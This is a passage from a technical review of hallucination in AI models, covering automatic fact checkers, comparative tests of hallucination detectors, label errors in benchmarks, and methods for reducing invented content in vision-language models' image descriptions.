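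The result depends on the evidence the checker uses. If it had used only the text with the misprint, it would have kept 1932. If it had found a web page that repeats the mistake about Finch, it would have kept that mistake too. And if Finch really had designed the bridge but no page mentioned it, the checker would have deleted a true claim. To avoid this, a system might keep claims it finds no evidence for and mark them as unverified.

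The model that revises a sentence can introduce a new error. Checking the new version reduces this risk but requires more computation. When Prasad and colleagues inserted corrections while a model was still writing, its later statements also became more accurate. This suggests that correcting each answer before the next question might reduce the errors that build up over a conversation.

### How accurate checkers are

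Fan and colleagues compared three automatic checkers with two postgraduate students, who spent around 10 hours checking ten answers to the research questions. Together, the answers contained a little over 120 claims. The table shows how often the students agreed with each other (first row) and how often each checker agreed with the labels the students settled on together.

| Checker | Is the reference right? | Does it support the claim? |
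|---|---|---|
| Second student | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's checker | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE | 94.0% | 81.8% |

All three were about as good as a person at checking references, and somewhat worse at judging whether sources supported the claims. The three-point gap between HalluHard's checker and the OpenAI model is only about four claims, so it could be chance. The difference in cost is more convincing, since HalluHard's checker took about as long but cost roughly a third as much. Its searches for all ten answers cost $0.11, and the rest went to GPT-5-mini, the small model that judged the evidence.

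If the checker had an error rate of 12% and were equally likely to misjudge supported and unsupported claims, Opus 4.5's measured rate of 29.6% on research questions with search would correspond to a true rate of about 23%. The 84.0% without search would correspond to about 95%. The absolute rates are therefore uncertain, but the benefit of search is far too large to come from the checker's mistakes.

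Errors can enter at each stage of checking:

- **Splitting.** A claim can lose its context. Fan and colleagues gave up on checking code piece by piece because an answer may define its own function and then call it. A web search for that function finds nothing, so the checker wrongly reports an invention.
- **Finding evidence.** SAFE sees only the short extracts that a search engine returns. If the evidence is in a table or a footnote, SAFE may reject a true claim, and an ambiguous extract can lead it to accept a false one. HalluHard's checker opens web pages and PDF files and keeps searching, up to five times, until it has enough evidence. But it then passes on only about 1,500 words, so it can still miss the relevant part.
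- **Judging entailment.** The judge may overlook a qualification or treat a similar statement as equivalent. Vectara's *FaithJudge*, which *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* introduces, addresses this by showing the judge examples of hallucinations that people have labeled.

When the source is already known, the checker can skip the search. *Graph Alignment Topology as an Inductive Bias for Grounding Detection* (2026) reports an F1 score of 89.2% for its own checker on MedHallu, a set of medical answers. F1 combines the share of hallucinations caught (91.1% here) with the share of warnings that were right (87.4%). GPT-4o scored 87.7%, and Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, scored 73.4%. The scores for the other models came from earlier publications, so the 1.5-point gap between the paper's checker and GPT-4o may not mean much.

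As with probes, false alarms would make up a larger share of the warnings in ordinary use than in the test. The figures imply that about half of the test answers were hallucinated and that the checker wrongly flagged about 13% of the sound ones. If only 10 of every 100 answers were hallucinated, withholding every flagged answer would stop about 9 bad answers and 12 good ones. Only about 1% of the remaining answers would be hallucinated, but the loss of 12 good answers is a reason to have a person or a second checker review flagged answers before the system deletes them.

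The checks that need the least computation don't use a language model to judge entailment. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes a program that looks for the values in an answer, such as amounts and dates, in the source document. It accepts exact or close matches, tests whether related figures add up, and combines the results into one score. Developers can tune it on RAGTruth, a collection of almost 18,000 responses in which people marked the unsupported passages. The check is quick and suits invoices and forms. But it looks mainly at the values, so it could accept "revenue was $5 million" when the source gives $5 million as the cost.

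### What retrieval can and cannot fix

Retrieval is most useful when the model lacks a fact that someone has written down. It can supply rare facts, facts that changed after training, and the exact details of a reference. It also makes invented sources much rarer, as results on the research questions in HalluHard show.

Retrieval can't correct errors in a source, so a model that copies the misprinted date is wrong even though it is faithful to its document. If two documents disagree, the system needs a rule for choosing between them, such as preferring the county record to a travel blog. When nobody has published a fact, retrieval does little except give the model a reason to abstain. But finding no page about the bridge's designer doesn't prove that a particular name is wrong.

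A model can also misread a source even when the correct information is in the prompt. For example, it may give the date a page was last updated as its publication date. Retrieving more documents may make this worse by adding more details that could be mistaken for the answer. An entailment check, which tests whether the source supports the claim, can catch the mistake if the model running the check doesn't misread the page in the same way.

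Miscalculations need a different tool from source checking. Suppose a company's reports give revenue of $40 million one year and $46 million the next, and the model writes that revenue grew by 12%. Both revenue figures are in the sources, but the correct growth rate, 15%, may not be. If it isn't, a checker that searches for the growth rate will find nothing and may flag the right answer as readily as the wrong one. Fan and colleagues exclude such reasoning errors from their definition of hallucination, along with errors that come from retrieving irrelevant documents, so HalluHard's rates don't measure them. A calculator would easily give the correct growth rate, as long as the model enters the right two numbers.

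## How detectors perform in comparative tests

Papers that introduce a detector usually report that it beats earlier ones, but they use different models, questions and labels, so their results are hard to compare. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 tested many detectors under the same conditions and found less impressive results than the original papers suggest.

### Precision, recall and AUROC

A detector scores each answer and flags those that score above a threshold. Recall is the share of hallucinated answers that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are hallucinated.

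Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers, 5% of which are hallucinated. A detector catches 80% of the hallucinated answers and wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Not hallucinated | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Recall is 80%, but precision is only 40/135, or about 30%, so about seven in ten warnings are false alarms. The detector could still help a person who checks only the 135 flagged answers, because 40 of the 50 bad ones are among them and only 1.2% of the unflagged answers are hallucinated. But a system that deleted every flagged answer would remove 95 good answers along with the 40 bad ones.

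If $\pi$ is the share of answers that are hallucinated, $r$ is the recall and $f$ is the share of sound answers wrongly flagged, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}.$$

A detector could have a precision of 89% if half the answers were hallucinated, but only 7% if 1% were. It can therefore do well on a test set full of errors and still produce mostly false alarms when it monitors a model that rarely hallucinates.

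AUROC here is the chance that a hallucinated answer gets a higher score than a sound one, and it doesn't depend on $\pi$. It equals the area under the curve that plots $r$ against $f$ as the threshold changes. If the detector in the example gave only a yes-or-no flag, its AUROC would be $(0.8+0.9)/2=0.85$. That is higher than the overall average of any detector in the largest comparison below, even though most of the example detector's warnings are wrong.

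### OpenHalDet

In *OpenHalDet*, Li and colleagues compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets. The datasets cover several kinds of question answering, summaries, answers from retrieved documents, mathematics, science, code, tool use and multilingual reading. Every detector scored the same responses. GPT-4o-mini compared each response with reference answers and labeled it correct, hallucinated or an abstention. The researchers left out the abstentions. The "hallucinated" label therefore includes wrong calculations and faulty code.

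The table shows AUROC averaged over the 17 datasets for eight of the methods.

| Detector | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA (probe) | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| MIND (probe) | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| PRISM (probe) | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Asking the model if its answer is right | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Token probability | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
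| SelfCheckGPT with an entailment model | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Stated confidence | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

SAPLMA, the probe from Azaria and Mitchell's 2023 paper, is still among the best detectors. All three probes in the table learned from answers labeled right or wrong. Access to the model's activations isn't enough by itself, since CCS, which uses them to learn a truth direction without labels, averaged only 0.57 to 0.60.

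However, Li and colleagues trained the probes separately for each dataset, on 60% of its answers, and tested them on another 20%. The scores show how well a probe works when a developer already has labeled answers to the same kind of question. They didn't test any probe on a different dataset, and Cavus and colleagues' results suggest that scores would often be much lower if they had.

Semantic entropy did surprisingly badly in Li and colleagues' tests, given its average of 0.79 in Farquhar and colleagues' tests. The kind of task explains part of the difference. Semantic entropy scored 0.71 to 0.79 on TriviaQA but only 0.50 to 0.55, close to chance, on grade-school mathematics. Two correct solutions may use different steps, so an entailment model could easily put them in different groups. Li and colleagues also used five samples instead of ten, and a fairly small entailment model. Their result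 is stronger evidence that semantic entropy suits short factual answers than that it fails in general.

No detector was best in every test. The highest score for any method was 0.93 on tool use but only 0.70 on summaries. Scores also depended on the model. On answers from retrieved documents, PRISM scored 0.80 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.60 with Qwen3 8B.

Token probability is a strong baseline given how quickly it runs. It beat semantic entropy on average for all four models. Scoring 100 answers took about 5 seconds with either token probability or SAPLMA, compared with about 440 seconds for most methods that need five extra answers.

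Weak detectors probably look slightly better in this study than they should. Li and colleagues used the test answers to decide whether a high score meant hallucinated or correct, so no AUROC could fall below 0.5. The effect is largest on small test sets. For Llama 3.2 3B, the test set from HumanEval, a set of coding problems, had only 33 answers, and a detector that gave random scores would average an AUROC of about 0.59 on it.

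### HalluScan

Cherif ran a smaller comparison, with six detectors and 600 answers from four models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. These are the AUROCs for all the answers together:

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Asking the model to rate its own answer | 0.69 |
| Agreement between sampled answers | 0.64 |
| Entailment model | 0.58 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.53 |
| Language model as judge | 0.51 |
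| Retrieval and entailment | 0.45 |

Like OpenHalDet, HalluScan found that a model's assessment of its own answer is a better signal than semantic entropy, and that methods without labeled training data are far from reliable. The detector that searches for evidence did worst of all in HalluScan. It gave almost every answer a score near 0.94, so the poor result of this one implementation is weak evidence against checking sources in general.

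Like semantic entropy, the judge and the retrieval method tended to score correct answers higher, so Cherif reversed the scores of all three. This lowered the retrieval method's combined AUROC from 0.55 to 0.45. The right direction evidently differs between sets of questions. Even a detector that needs no training therefore needs some labeled answers to check whether a high score indicates a hallucination or a correct answer.

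Cherif also tested whether a threshold chosen on one dataset works on another, using F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged over the six detectors. The hallucination rates were 93% on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, 74% on Natural Questions, and 2.5% on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

| Questions tested | Threshold from TruthfulQA | Threshold from ARC-Challenge | Flagging every answer |
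|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| Natural Questions | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.05 |

The last column follows from the hallucination rates. Flagging every answer would have beaten the scores of 0.85 and 0.82. F1 here mostly reflects how common hallucinations are in the test set. Cherif concludes that developers should set a separate threshold for each subject, which seems right, although ARC-Challenge had only five hallucinated answers to learn from.

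### Faulty labels and test sets

Many studies labeled answers automatically by counting the words each answer shared with a reference answer. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) found that such labels had inflated detectors' scores and that answer length was a strong baseline.

Suppose a model is asked when the imaginary Vellan Bridge opened. The reference answer is "1931", and the model writes "The Vellan Bridge opened to the public in 1931". Only one of its nine words is in the reference, so the F1 score for shared words is 0.2, and at a typical threshold the answer would count as a hallucination. The bare answer "1931" would score 1. A detector that only gave longer answers higher scores would then seem to detect hallucinations. Conversely, if the reference is "The Vellan Bridge opened in 1931", the false answer "The Vellan Bridge opened in 1932" shares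 five of its six words and would probably count as correct.

Labels from a language model judge, as in OpenHalDet, avoid this problem because they depend on meaning. But they can still be wrong when the reference answers are incomplete or the judge makes a mistake.

Test sets can also contain clues to which answers are false. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detectors on 12 open models and six collections of text. A simple program that measures text similarity, with no access to a model's internals, got nearly perfect scores on widely used benchmarks. This could happen if, for example, a benchmark's false answers were deliberately written to be false and differ in style from the true ones.

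When Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested detectors under controlled conditions, most established ones did little better than chance. The consistent exceptions were SAPLMA and the researchers' own probe, DRIFT. SAPLMA also did well in OpenHalDet, which used different controls, so its success is unlikely to come entirely from the quirks of one benchmark.

### Which errors detectors miss

An average over all wrong answers can hide large differences between kinds of error. Kim and colleagues first checked whether researchers separate these kinds by auditing 91 papers on text models with "hallucination" in the title, published at five major conferences from 2021 to 2025. Only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error, while 40% counted any factual error, 21% meant output unfaithful to a source, and 4% meant output that contradicts itself. Of 24 first authors surveyed, 23 said hallucination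 should be distinguished from uncertainty, but only 4 said their own work had done so.

Kim and colleagues then tested 14 methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. To label the errors, they asked each question in up to 30 equivalent wordings, with different instructions and five sampling settings. They called an error a "semantic illusion" if any variation corrected it. If none did, they called it a "confabulation" when the model never expressed doubt, and "expressed uncertainty" when it expressed doubt at least once.

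They did this once with instructions that asked only for an answer, and once with instructions that also invited the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain. The table shows how common each kind was with ten rewordings, and the average share that seven uncertainty-based detectors missed.

| Kind of error | Share of errors, answer only | Missed | Share of errors, doubt invited | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
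| Semantic illusion | 62% | 36% | 64% | 36% |
| Confabulation | 36% | 34% | 4% | 50% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 23% | 32% | 31% |

Inviting doubt turned most confabulations into expressed uncertainty. The detectors missed half of the confabulations that remained, but these were only 4% of the errors, and the miss rate varied widely between detectors, with a standard deviation of 33.5 percentage points. The 50% figure is a rough indication that confabulations that persist are hard to detect, and shouldn't be quoted as a general miss rate.

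Kim and colleagues also found that these detectors scored expressed uncertainty higher than real hallucinations, which they count as a failure. That seems too harsh, because the labels depend on all the variations, while the detectors received only the original question. A model might confidently give a false answer to the original question and say "I don't know" only when the instruction is added. The label would then be expressed uncertainty, but a detector would be correct to flag the original answer.

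Illusions are also hard to separate from confabulations, because a single right answer among the rewordings is enough to make an error a semantic illusion. For half of the illusions, the right answer appeared in no more than 17% of the rewordings with Gemma and 13% with Llama, so some of these right answers may be lucky guesses. However, the labels were fairly stable after about ten rewordings, and the rewordings didn't make the right answer more likely by giving hints.

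The distinction does help predict which errors a method can correct. Uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected but only 2% to 4% of the confabulations. Methods that add external knowledge corrected about 20% of the confabulations they detected. Kim and colleagues suggest that the added knowledge often didn't include the missing fact. They recommend trying other wordings before using retrieval. In their audit, 15% of the papers concluded that new knowledge was necessary, and most of those had never tested whether rewording would fix the error.

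### Do the results apply to frontier models?

Most of these tests used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. Li and colleagues also ran the detectors on Llama 3.3 70B with seven of their datasets. The three probes averaged 0.76 to 0.80 and semantic entropy averaged 0.62, a ranking similar to that for smaller models. But on TriviaQA, the entailment version of SelfCheckGPT fell from 0.92 with Llama 3.1 8B to 0.72 with the 70B model. This could be because larger models make fewer errors that vary between samples, as Tan and colleagues found, although semantic entropy's score barely changed (0.71 and 0.70).

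Frontier models probably also make a different mix of errors. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored nearly all the facts they were tested on, so fewer of their errors should come from missing knowledge. When models abstain more often, a larger share of their remaining errors are confident ones, which are hard to detect from the output alone. As models hallucinate less, false alarms make up a larger share of the answers flagged by a detector with the same AUROC.

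Trained probes are therefore more likely to keep their advantage on frontier models than to keep any particular miss rate. This advantage will mainly help the companies that make those models, because they have access to the activations.

### Why detectors need examples of errors

Karbasi and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, give a theoretical reason to expect that labeled errors matter. In their setting, a detector receives correct statements one at a time and can query the model without limit. It succeeds if, after some finite point, it always gives the right verdict on whether the model hallucinates. They prove that this is as hard as language identification, a classic problem with no general solution, in which the task is to work out which of many possible languages a series of examples comes from.

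The earlier example with even and odd numbers shows the difficulty. The valid odd numbers may or may not stop at some unknown limit, and the model writes numbers of every size, so it hallucinates only if there is a limit.

Suppose the largest odd number among the examples so far is 101. If no larger one appears, the detector must eventually report that the limit is 101 and that the model hallucinates. Someone choosing the examples can wait for this report and then reveal 103. The detector must then revise its answer, and the same can happen with 105, 107 and so on. If this continues forever, all odd numbers are valid and the model never hallucinated, but the detector has wrongly flagged it infinitely many times.

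Labeled errors solve the problem. The detector can operate as if there is no limit until it receives an odd number labeled invalid. If there is a limit, such an example will eventually appear, and the detector can give the right verdict from then on. Karbasi and colleagues prove that reliable detection is possible in general when the detector has both correct examples and labeled errors.

This gives developers a reason to pay experts to label a model's mistakes instead of only collecting more correct text. The success of probes trained on right and wrong answers is consistent with the theorem but doesn't depend on it. The theorem is about a worst-case guarantee, and it doesn't give an error rate or the number of examples needed. A method such as SelfCheckGPT can still catch many hallucinations without labeled errors, but a developer needs some labeled errors to measure how many it misses.

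## Vision-language models that describe what is not in the image

A vision-language model can write things that contradict a photograph even when the photograph is in its input. Suppose a photograph shows a woman pushing a blue bicycle across a bridge, with a dog behind her. A sign beside a parked car reads "Closed Sunday", and a boat passes below. The model writes, "A woman pushes a red bicycle across a bridge, with a dog in front of her. A sign next to a bench says 'Closed Monday'."

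The bench is an invented object, "red" is a wrong attribute, "in front of" is a wrong relation, and "Monday" is misread text. All four are faithfulness errors. Most research has focused on invented objects, probably because they are the easiest to count.

### Counting invented objects in captions

The usual measure is CHAIR, which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced with their 2018 study of captions. It has two versions:

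$$\mathrm{CHAIR}_i=\frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}},\qquad \mathrm{CHAIR}_s=\frac{\text{sentences with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all sentences}}.$$

CHAIR covers the 80 kinds of object labeled in COCO, a large collection of photographs. The caption above mentions four of them (a person, a bicycle, a dog and a bench), and only the bench is absent from the image. $\mathrm{CHAIR}_i$ is 1/4, or 25%, and $\mathrm{CHAIR}_s$ is 1/2, or 50%. Some recent papers, such as *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), count whole captions instead of sentences, which would make $\mathrm{CHAIR}_s$ 100%. The wrong color, position and day don't affect either score.

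A model can get a perfect CHAIR score of 0% by writing very little, such as "A woman on a bridge." *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) therefore also reports recall, the share of the marked objects that the caption mentions. The photograph has five marked objects (the woman, bicycle, dog, car and boat), so recall is 60% for the long caption and 20% for the short one. A method that lowers both CHAIR and recall may only be making the captions less detailed.

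### Asking yes-or-no questions

CHAIR scores also change with the wording of the instruction, so *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) replaced captions with questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" This test, POPE, usually has 500 COCO photographs and six questions about each. Three ask about objects that are present, and three about objects that are absent. There are three ways to choose the absent objects:

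- Random: any objects not marked in the photograph.
- Popular: the absent objects that are most common in the whole collection.
- Adversarial: the absent objects that most often appear together with the objects in the photograph.

Each version has 3,000 questions, and the correct answer to half of them is "yes". The main score is F1 for the "yes" answers. *H-POPE* (2024) extends the method to attributes.

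Many of POPE's labels are wrong. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, had two people relabel the photographs by consensus. About 9.3% of the questions labeled "yes" should have been labeled "no", and 13.8% were ambiguous. For example, a scooter had been labeled a motorcycle, and parsley had been labeled broccoli. Another 1.7% of the questions labeled "no" should have been labeled "yes", often because an annotator had missed a person in the background, and 4.3% were ambiguous.

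The corrected labels changed the ranking of the 17 models that Neuhaus and Hein tested. InternVL2.5-26B fell from first to tenth, and Ovis2-4B rose from third to first. InternVL2.5-26B answered "yes" to 54% of the questions, compared with 46% for Ovis2-4B, so it had benefited more from questions wrongly labeled "yes".

As on AA-Omniscience, label errors matter most when a system is accurate. *SpecLook* (2026) examined 234 POPE answers that its system had apparently got wrong after one look at the image. With the corrected labels, 137 were right, 41 were about ambiguous cases, and only 56 were clearly wrong.

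### Why models describe things that are not there

One reason models describe absent objects is that some objects often appear together in the training data. InternVL2.5-26B wrongly said "yes" to 4% of POPE's random absent objects, 15% of the popular ones and 24% of the adversarial ones, which often accompany the objects in the image. Label errors contribute to this rise, because the adversarial objects are more likely to be in the photograph even when they are labelled absent. But only 9.5% of the adversarial "no" labels were wrong or ambiguous, so label errors can't explain the whole rise of 20 percentage points.

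*Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (Leng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested this cause by adding random noise to images. As the noise increased, models more often invented objects that are common in COCO or that often appear with the objects in the image.

The same experiment shows how expectations learned from text can override the image. As the noise in a photograph of a black banana increased, the model gave "black" a lower probability and favored "yellow" and "green". This is partly reasonable, since a person who couldn't see the banana would also guess yellow, but it is a mistake to state the guess as if it came from the image.

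Another proposed cause is weak attention to the image in long answers. *First Logit Boosting* (2026) explains that each new word is farther from the image tokens than the last, which weakens the connection between them. *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention* (2024) rearranged the image tokens and raised POPE accuracy by 5.5 to 7.9 percentage points on three image collections. This is good evidence that the position of image tokens matters, but weaker evidence about long answers, because a POPE answer is a single word.

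*CONCOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests another reason why detailed answers contain more invented objects. A model continued either a plain opening or one with more descriptive words but no extra objects. The continuations were equally long, but 20.0% contained an invented object after the plain opening, compared with 31.7% after the descriptive one. The share of mentioned objects that were invented hardly changed (23.7% and 24.1%), so the descriptive opening may simply have led the model to name more objects, which gave it more chances to be wrong.

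The image encoder can also lose information. If two different scenes produce nearly the same image features, the rest of the model can't tell them apart, however long it reasons. This would explain why more reasoning barely improves counting on *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test described below. The result doesn't prove that the encoder is at fault, though, because the features may contain the right information and the model may fail to use it.

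### Answers about images that the model never received

The most extreme case is an answer about an image that doesn't exist. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) calls this a mirage and distinguishes it from a hallucination because the model invents the whole input instead of a detail. Under the definition used here, a mirage is a hallucination because nothing in the input supports the description.

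Researchers wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories and sent them without any images to GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models. More than 60% of the time on average, the models described visual details without expressing doubt. Gemini 3 Pro read a nonexistent license plate as BYR 3342 and counted exactly 98 people in a nonexistent crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a missing slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle.

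Adding a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the mirage rate to 90–100% for most models. Mirages were less common in the companies' own chat apps unless the prompt mentioned an attachment.

To see what a failed upload might do in medicine, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from five kinds of image, 200 times each, falsely telling it that an image was attached. "Normal" was among its most frequent answers, but it named diseases more often overall, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. The model is about a year old, so the rates may not apply to current models. The risk to patients is still clear, because someone who reads only the report cannot tell that the scan never arrived.

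### What this means for medical image benchmarks

Asadi and colleagues also gave four models the questions from six image and video benchmarks, with and without the images. They define the mirage score as

$$\text{mirage score}=\frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}}.$$

The models' mirage scores averaged 70% to 80% and were generally highest on medical benchmarks. These scores can understate how much images contribute, because the formula doesn't allow for lucky guesses. For example, the VQA-RAD benchmark consists of yes-or-no questions about radiology images. If a model gets 70% right with the images, guessing at random without them would give it a mirage score of about 71%.

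The paper also states that accuracy without images was always larger than the gain from adding them, but its figures for Gemini 3 Pro don't fit that claim. On MedXpertQA-MM, a medical benchmark, the model answered 37.9% of questions correctly without images (758 of 2,000) and 77.8% with them, a gain of 39.9 points.

Asadi and colleagues got a stronger result with a small model that can't process images. They trained the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large benchmark about chest X-rays, with the images removed. On the held-out test, it outperformed the leading vision-language models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It must have learned patterns in how the questions and answers were written. A high score on ReXVQA is therefore poor evidence that a model can read X-rays, though this result doesn't show that the other models ignored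 the images.

Benchmark designers often look for questions that a model can answer without the image by telling it that the image is missing and asking it to guess. GPT-5.1 did worse under this instruction than when it got the same questions with no mention of the missing image, so this check probably misses many such questions.

Asadi and colleagues propose removing every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without its image. This removed 74% to 77% of the questions from three benchmarks, and GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA, a set of microscopy questions, fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. However, the method removes too many questions, because some are answered correctly by chance. If three models guessed at random among five options, at least one would be right on $1-0.8^3\approx 49\%$ of questions. The method also tends to keep questions whose wording suggests a wrong answer,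 which may be why 15.4% is below the 20% expected from guessing. The cleaned benchmarks are useful for comparing the models, as Asadi and colleagues intend, but they don't measure how well a model interprets images.

### Visual contrastive decoding

Leng and colleagues tried to remove expectations from the output without retraining the model. At each step, their method computes the scores (logits) of the possible next tokens twice, once with the image $v$ and once with a noisy copy $v'$. It then uses

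$$(1+\alpha)\,\mathrm{logit}(y\mid v)-\alpha\,\mathrm{logit}(y\mid v'),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. A word that scores well even when the model can barely see the image probably comes from expectation, so subtracting the second score should penalize it.

Suppose the caption has reached "A sign next to a", and the only options for the next word are "bench" and "car". With the clear image, their scores are 2.0 and 1.8, so "bench" has a 55% chance. With the noisy image, their scores are 2.5 and 0.5. If $\alpha=1$, the new scores are $2\times2.0-2.5=1.5$ for "bench" and $2\times1.8-0.5=3.1$ for "car", so "car" has an 83% chance. This works only if the noise lowers the right word's score relative to the wrong word's.

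The subtraction can also give nonsensical tokens high scores, so the method first discards any token whose probability given the clear image is less than a fraction $\beta$, usually 0.1, of the most likely token's probability.

With LLaVA-1.5, an open model, the method raised accuracy on POPE's random questions from 83.3% to 87.7%. But the reported precision and recall imply that on the adversarial questions, the share of absent objects the model said were present rose from 15% to 22%. Accuracy improved only because the model also said "yes" to more of the objects that were there. With InstructBLIP, another model, the share of false "yes" answers fell from 27% to 20%, so the method doesn't always push models toward "yes".

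Yin, Si and Wang (2025) argue in *The Mirage of Performance Gains* that contrastive decoding's gains on POPE are unrelated to how well the model sees the image. When LLaVA-1.5 always chose its most likely answer, contrastive decoding raised accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6% on a set where the model said "yes" too rarely, but lowered it from 80.9% to 78.0% on a set where it already said "yes" too often. Adding "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt gave similar gains.

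When the model samples its answers instead, most of the gain comes from a rule that discards any token less than a tenth as likely as the top one. In one example, "no" had a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%, so the rule removed "yes" and the model always answered "no", with or without the noisy image.

Chen and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing the scores of five objects, only one of which was in the image, before discarding any tokens. They tested the original method and three variants on LLaVA-1.5-7B with 2,000 images. The last two columns show how many answers changed at $\alpha=1$.

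| Method | What changes in the second pass | Accuracy, $\alpha=1$ | Accuracy, $\alpha=3$ | Errors fixed | New errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 71.1% | 71.1% | – | – |
| Visual contrastive decoding | Noise in the image | 69.2% | 63.3% | 62 | 100 |
| ICD | The instruction | 77.5% | 83.2% | 135 | 8 |
| SID | The image tokens | 81.5% | 77.2% | 288 | 81 |
| AvisC | The image tokens | 83.1% | 87.2% | 255 | 15 |

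The original method made this model worse, and increasing the method's strength made it worse still. Yin and colleagues were right to doubt the method, but their conclusion seems too strong for the whole family of methods, because AvisC helped in all eight combinations of model and question type that Chen and colleagues tried. All the models were from the LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP families, which are several years old.

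Contrastive decoding needs two passes for each token, and *ClearSight* (2025) adds that the subtraction can make the text less coherent. Captions don't necessarily lose detail, however. In a test with only 24 images, GPT-4V rated LLaVA-1.5's descriptions slightly more detailed with the method than without it (3.85 versus 3.54 out of 10). Chen and colleagues also found more descriptive words with contrastive decoding, which may have drawbacks given the effect of descriptive openings in their other experiment.

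### Training on corrected captions

Preference training changes the model itself. An annotator corrects a caption, for example by changing "red" to "blue" and "bench" to "car", and training raises the probability of the corrected version $y^+$ relative to the original $y^-$. One common method, direct preference optimization, minimizes

$$-\ln\sigma\!\left(\gamma\left[\ln\frac{p(y^+\mid v,x)}{p_0(y^+\mid v,x)}-\ln\frac{p(y^-\mid v,x)}{p_0(y^-\mid v,x)}\right]\right),$$

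where $x$ is the prompt, $p_0$ is the model before this training, $\sigma$ is the function used in linear probes, and $\gamma$ controls how far the model may move from $p_0$. The loss falls when the corrected caption gains more probability than the original.

The two captions share most of their words, so the training signal comes mainly from the words the annotator changed. If the annotator instead chooses between two unrelated captions, the model may learn to imitate the length or style of the preferred ones. Short captions contain fewer errors, so a model trained this way can reduce CHAIR by leaving things out, which is another reason to report recall.

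Preference training isn't clearly better than changing how the model processes the image. In *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention*, the model with rearranged image tokens did about as well on POPE as LLaVA-RLHF, a version of LLaVA that was trained on human preferences and had a larger language model.

Training can also teach a model to decline when the image is missing or wrong. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) paired each training question with its proper image, a blank one, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of a different kind. It trained models to answer when given the proper image and decline otherwise. Across 10 base models, the rate of mirages on blank and wrong images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. The trained models no longer described blank images, and their remaining errors were on wrong images of the same kind, such as another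 patient's scan. The training also made the models sometimes decline to answer about valid images.

### Zooming in and checking with tools

A model that can use tools may also crop part of an image and process it again at full size. This can help because many encoders shrink large photographs before processing them. If a photograph is 4,000 pixels wide and the encoder accepts 1,000, a sign 200 pixels wide shrinks to 50. Cropping an 800-pixel region around the sign keeps the sign 200 pixels wide, so the model could then read "Sunday" correctly. Other tools can check a description by locating objects or reading text separately.

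Zooming can't add detail that the original photograph lacks, and it fails if the model crops the wrong region. A close crop also leaves out the surroundings, which the model may need to judge where things are. Each extra look takes time, so *SpecLook* answers some questions after a single view and checks others further. With the corrected POPE labels, 98.0% of its single-view answers were right. POPE asks only whether an object is present, so this result is little evidence of accuracy on small text or crowded scenes, where zooming should matter most.

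### Where current models stand

Current models answer most simple questions about images correctly, but not every time. Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 questions that people find easy, and 58% of the questions include an image. The questions are in groups of four similar ones, and each of 18 models answered every question six times without tools. The table shows accuracy on a single try, then the estimated chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it answers each of the four questions in a group four times.

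| Model | Single try, all questions | All 16 right, math and symbols | All 16 right, vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 75.2% | 51.5% |

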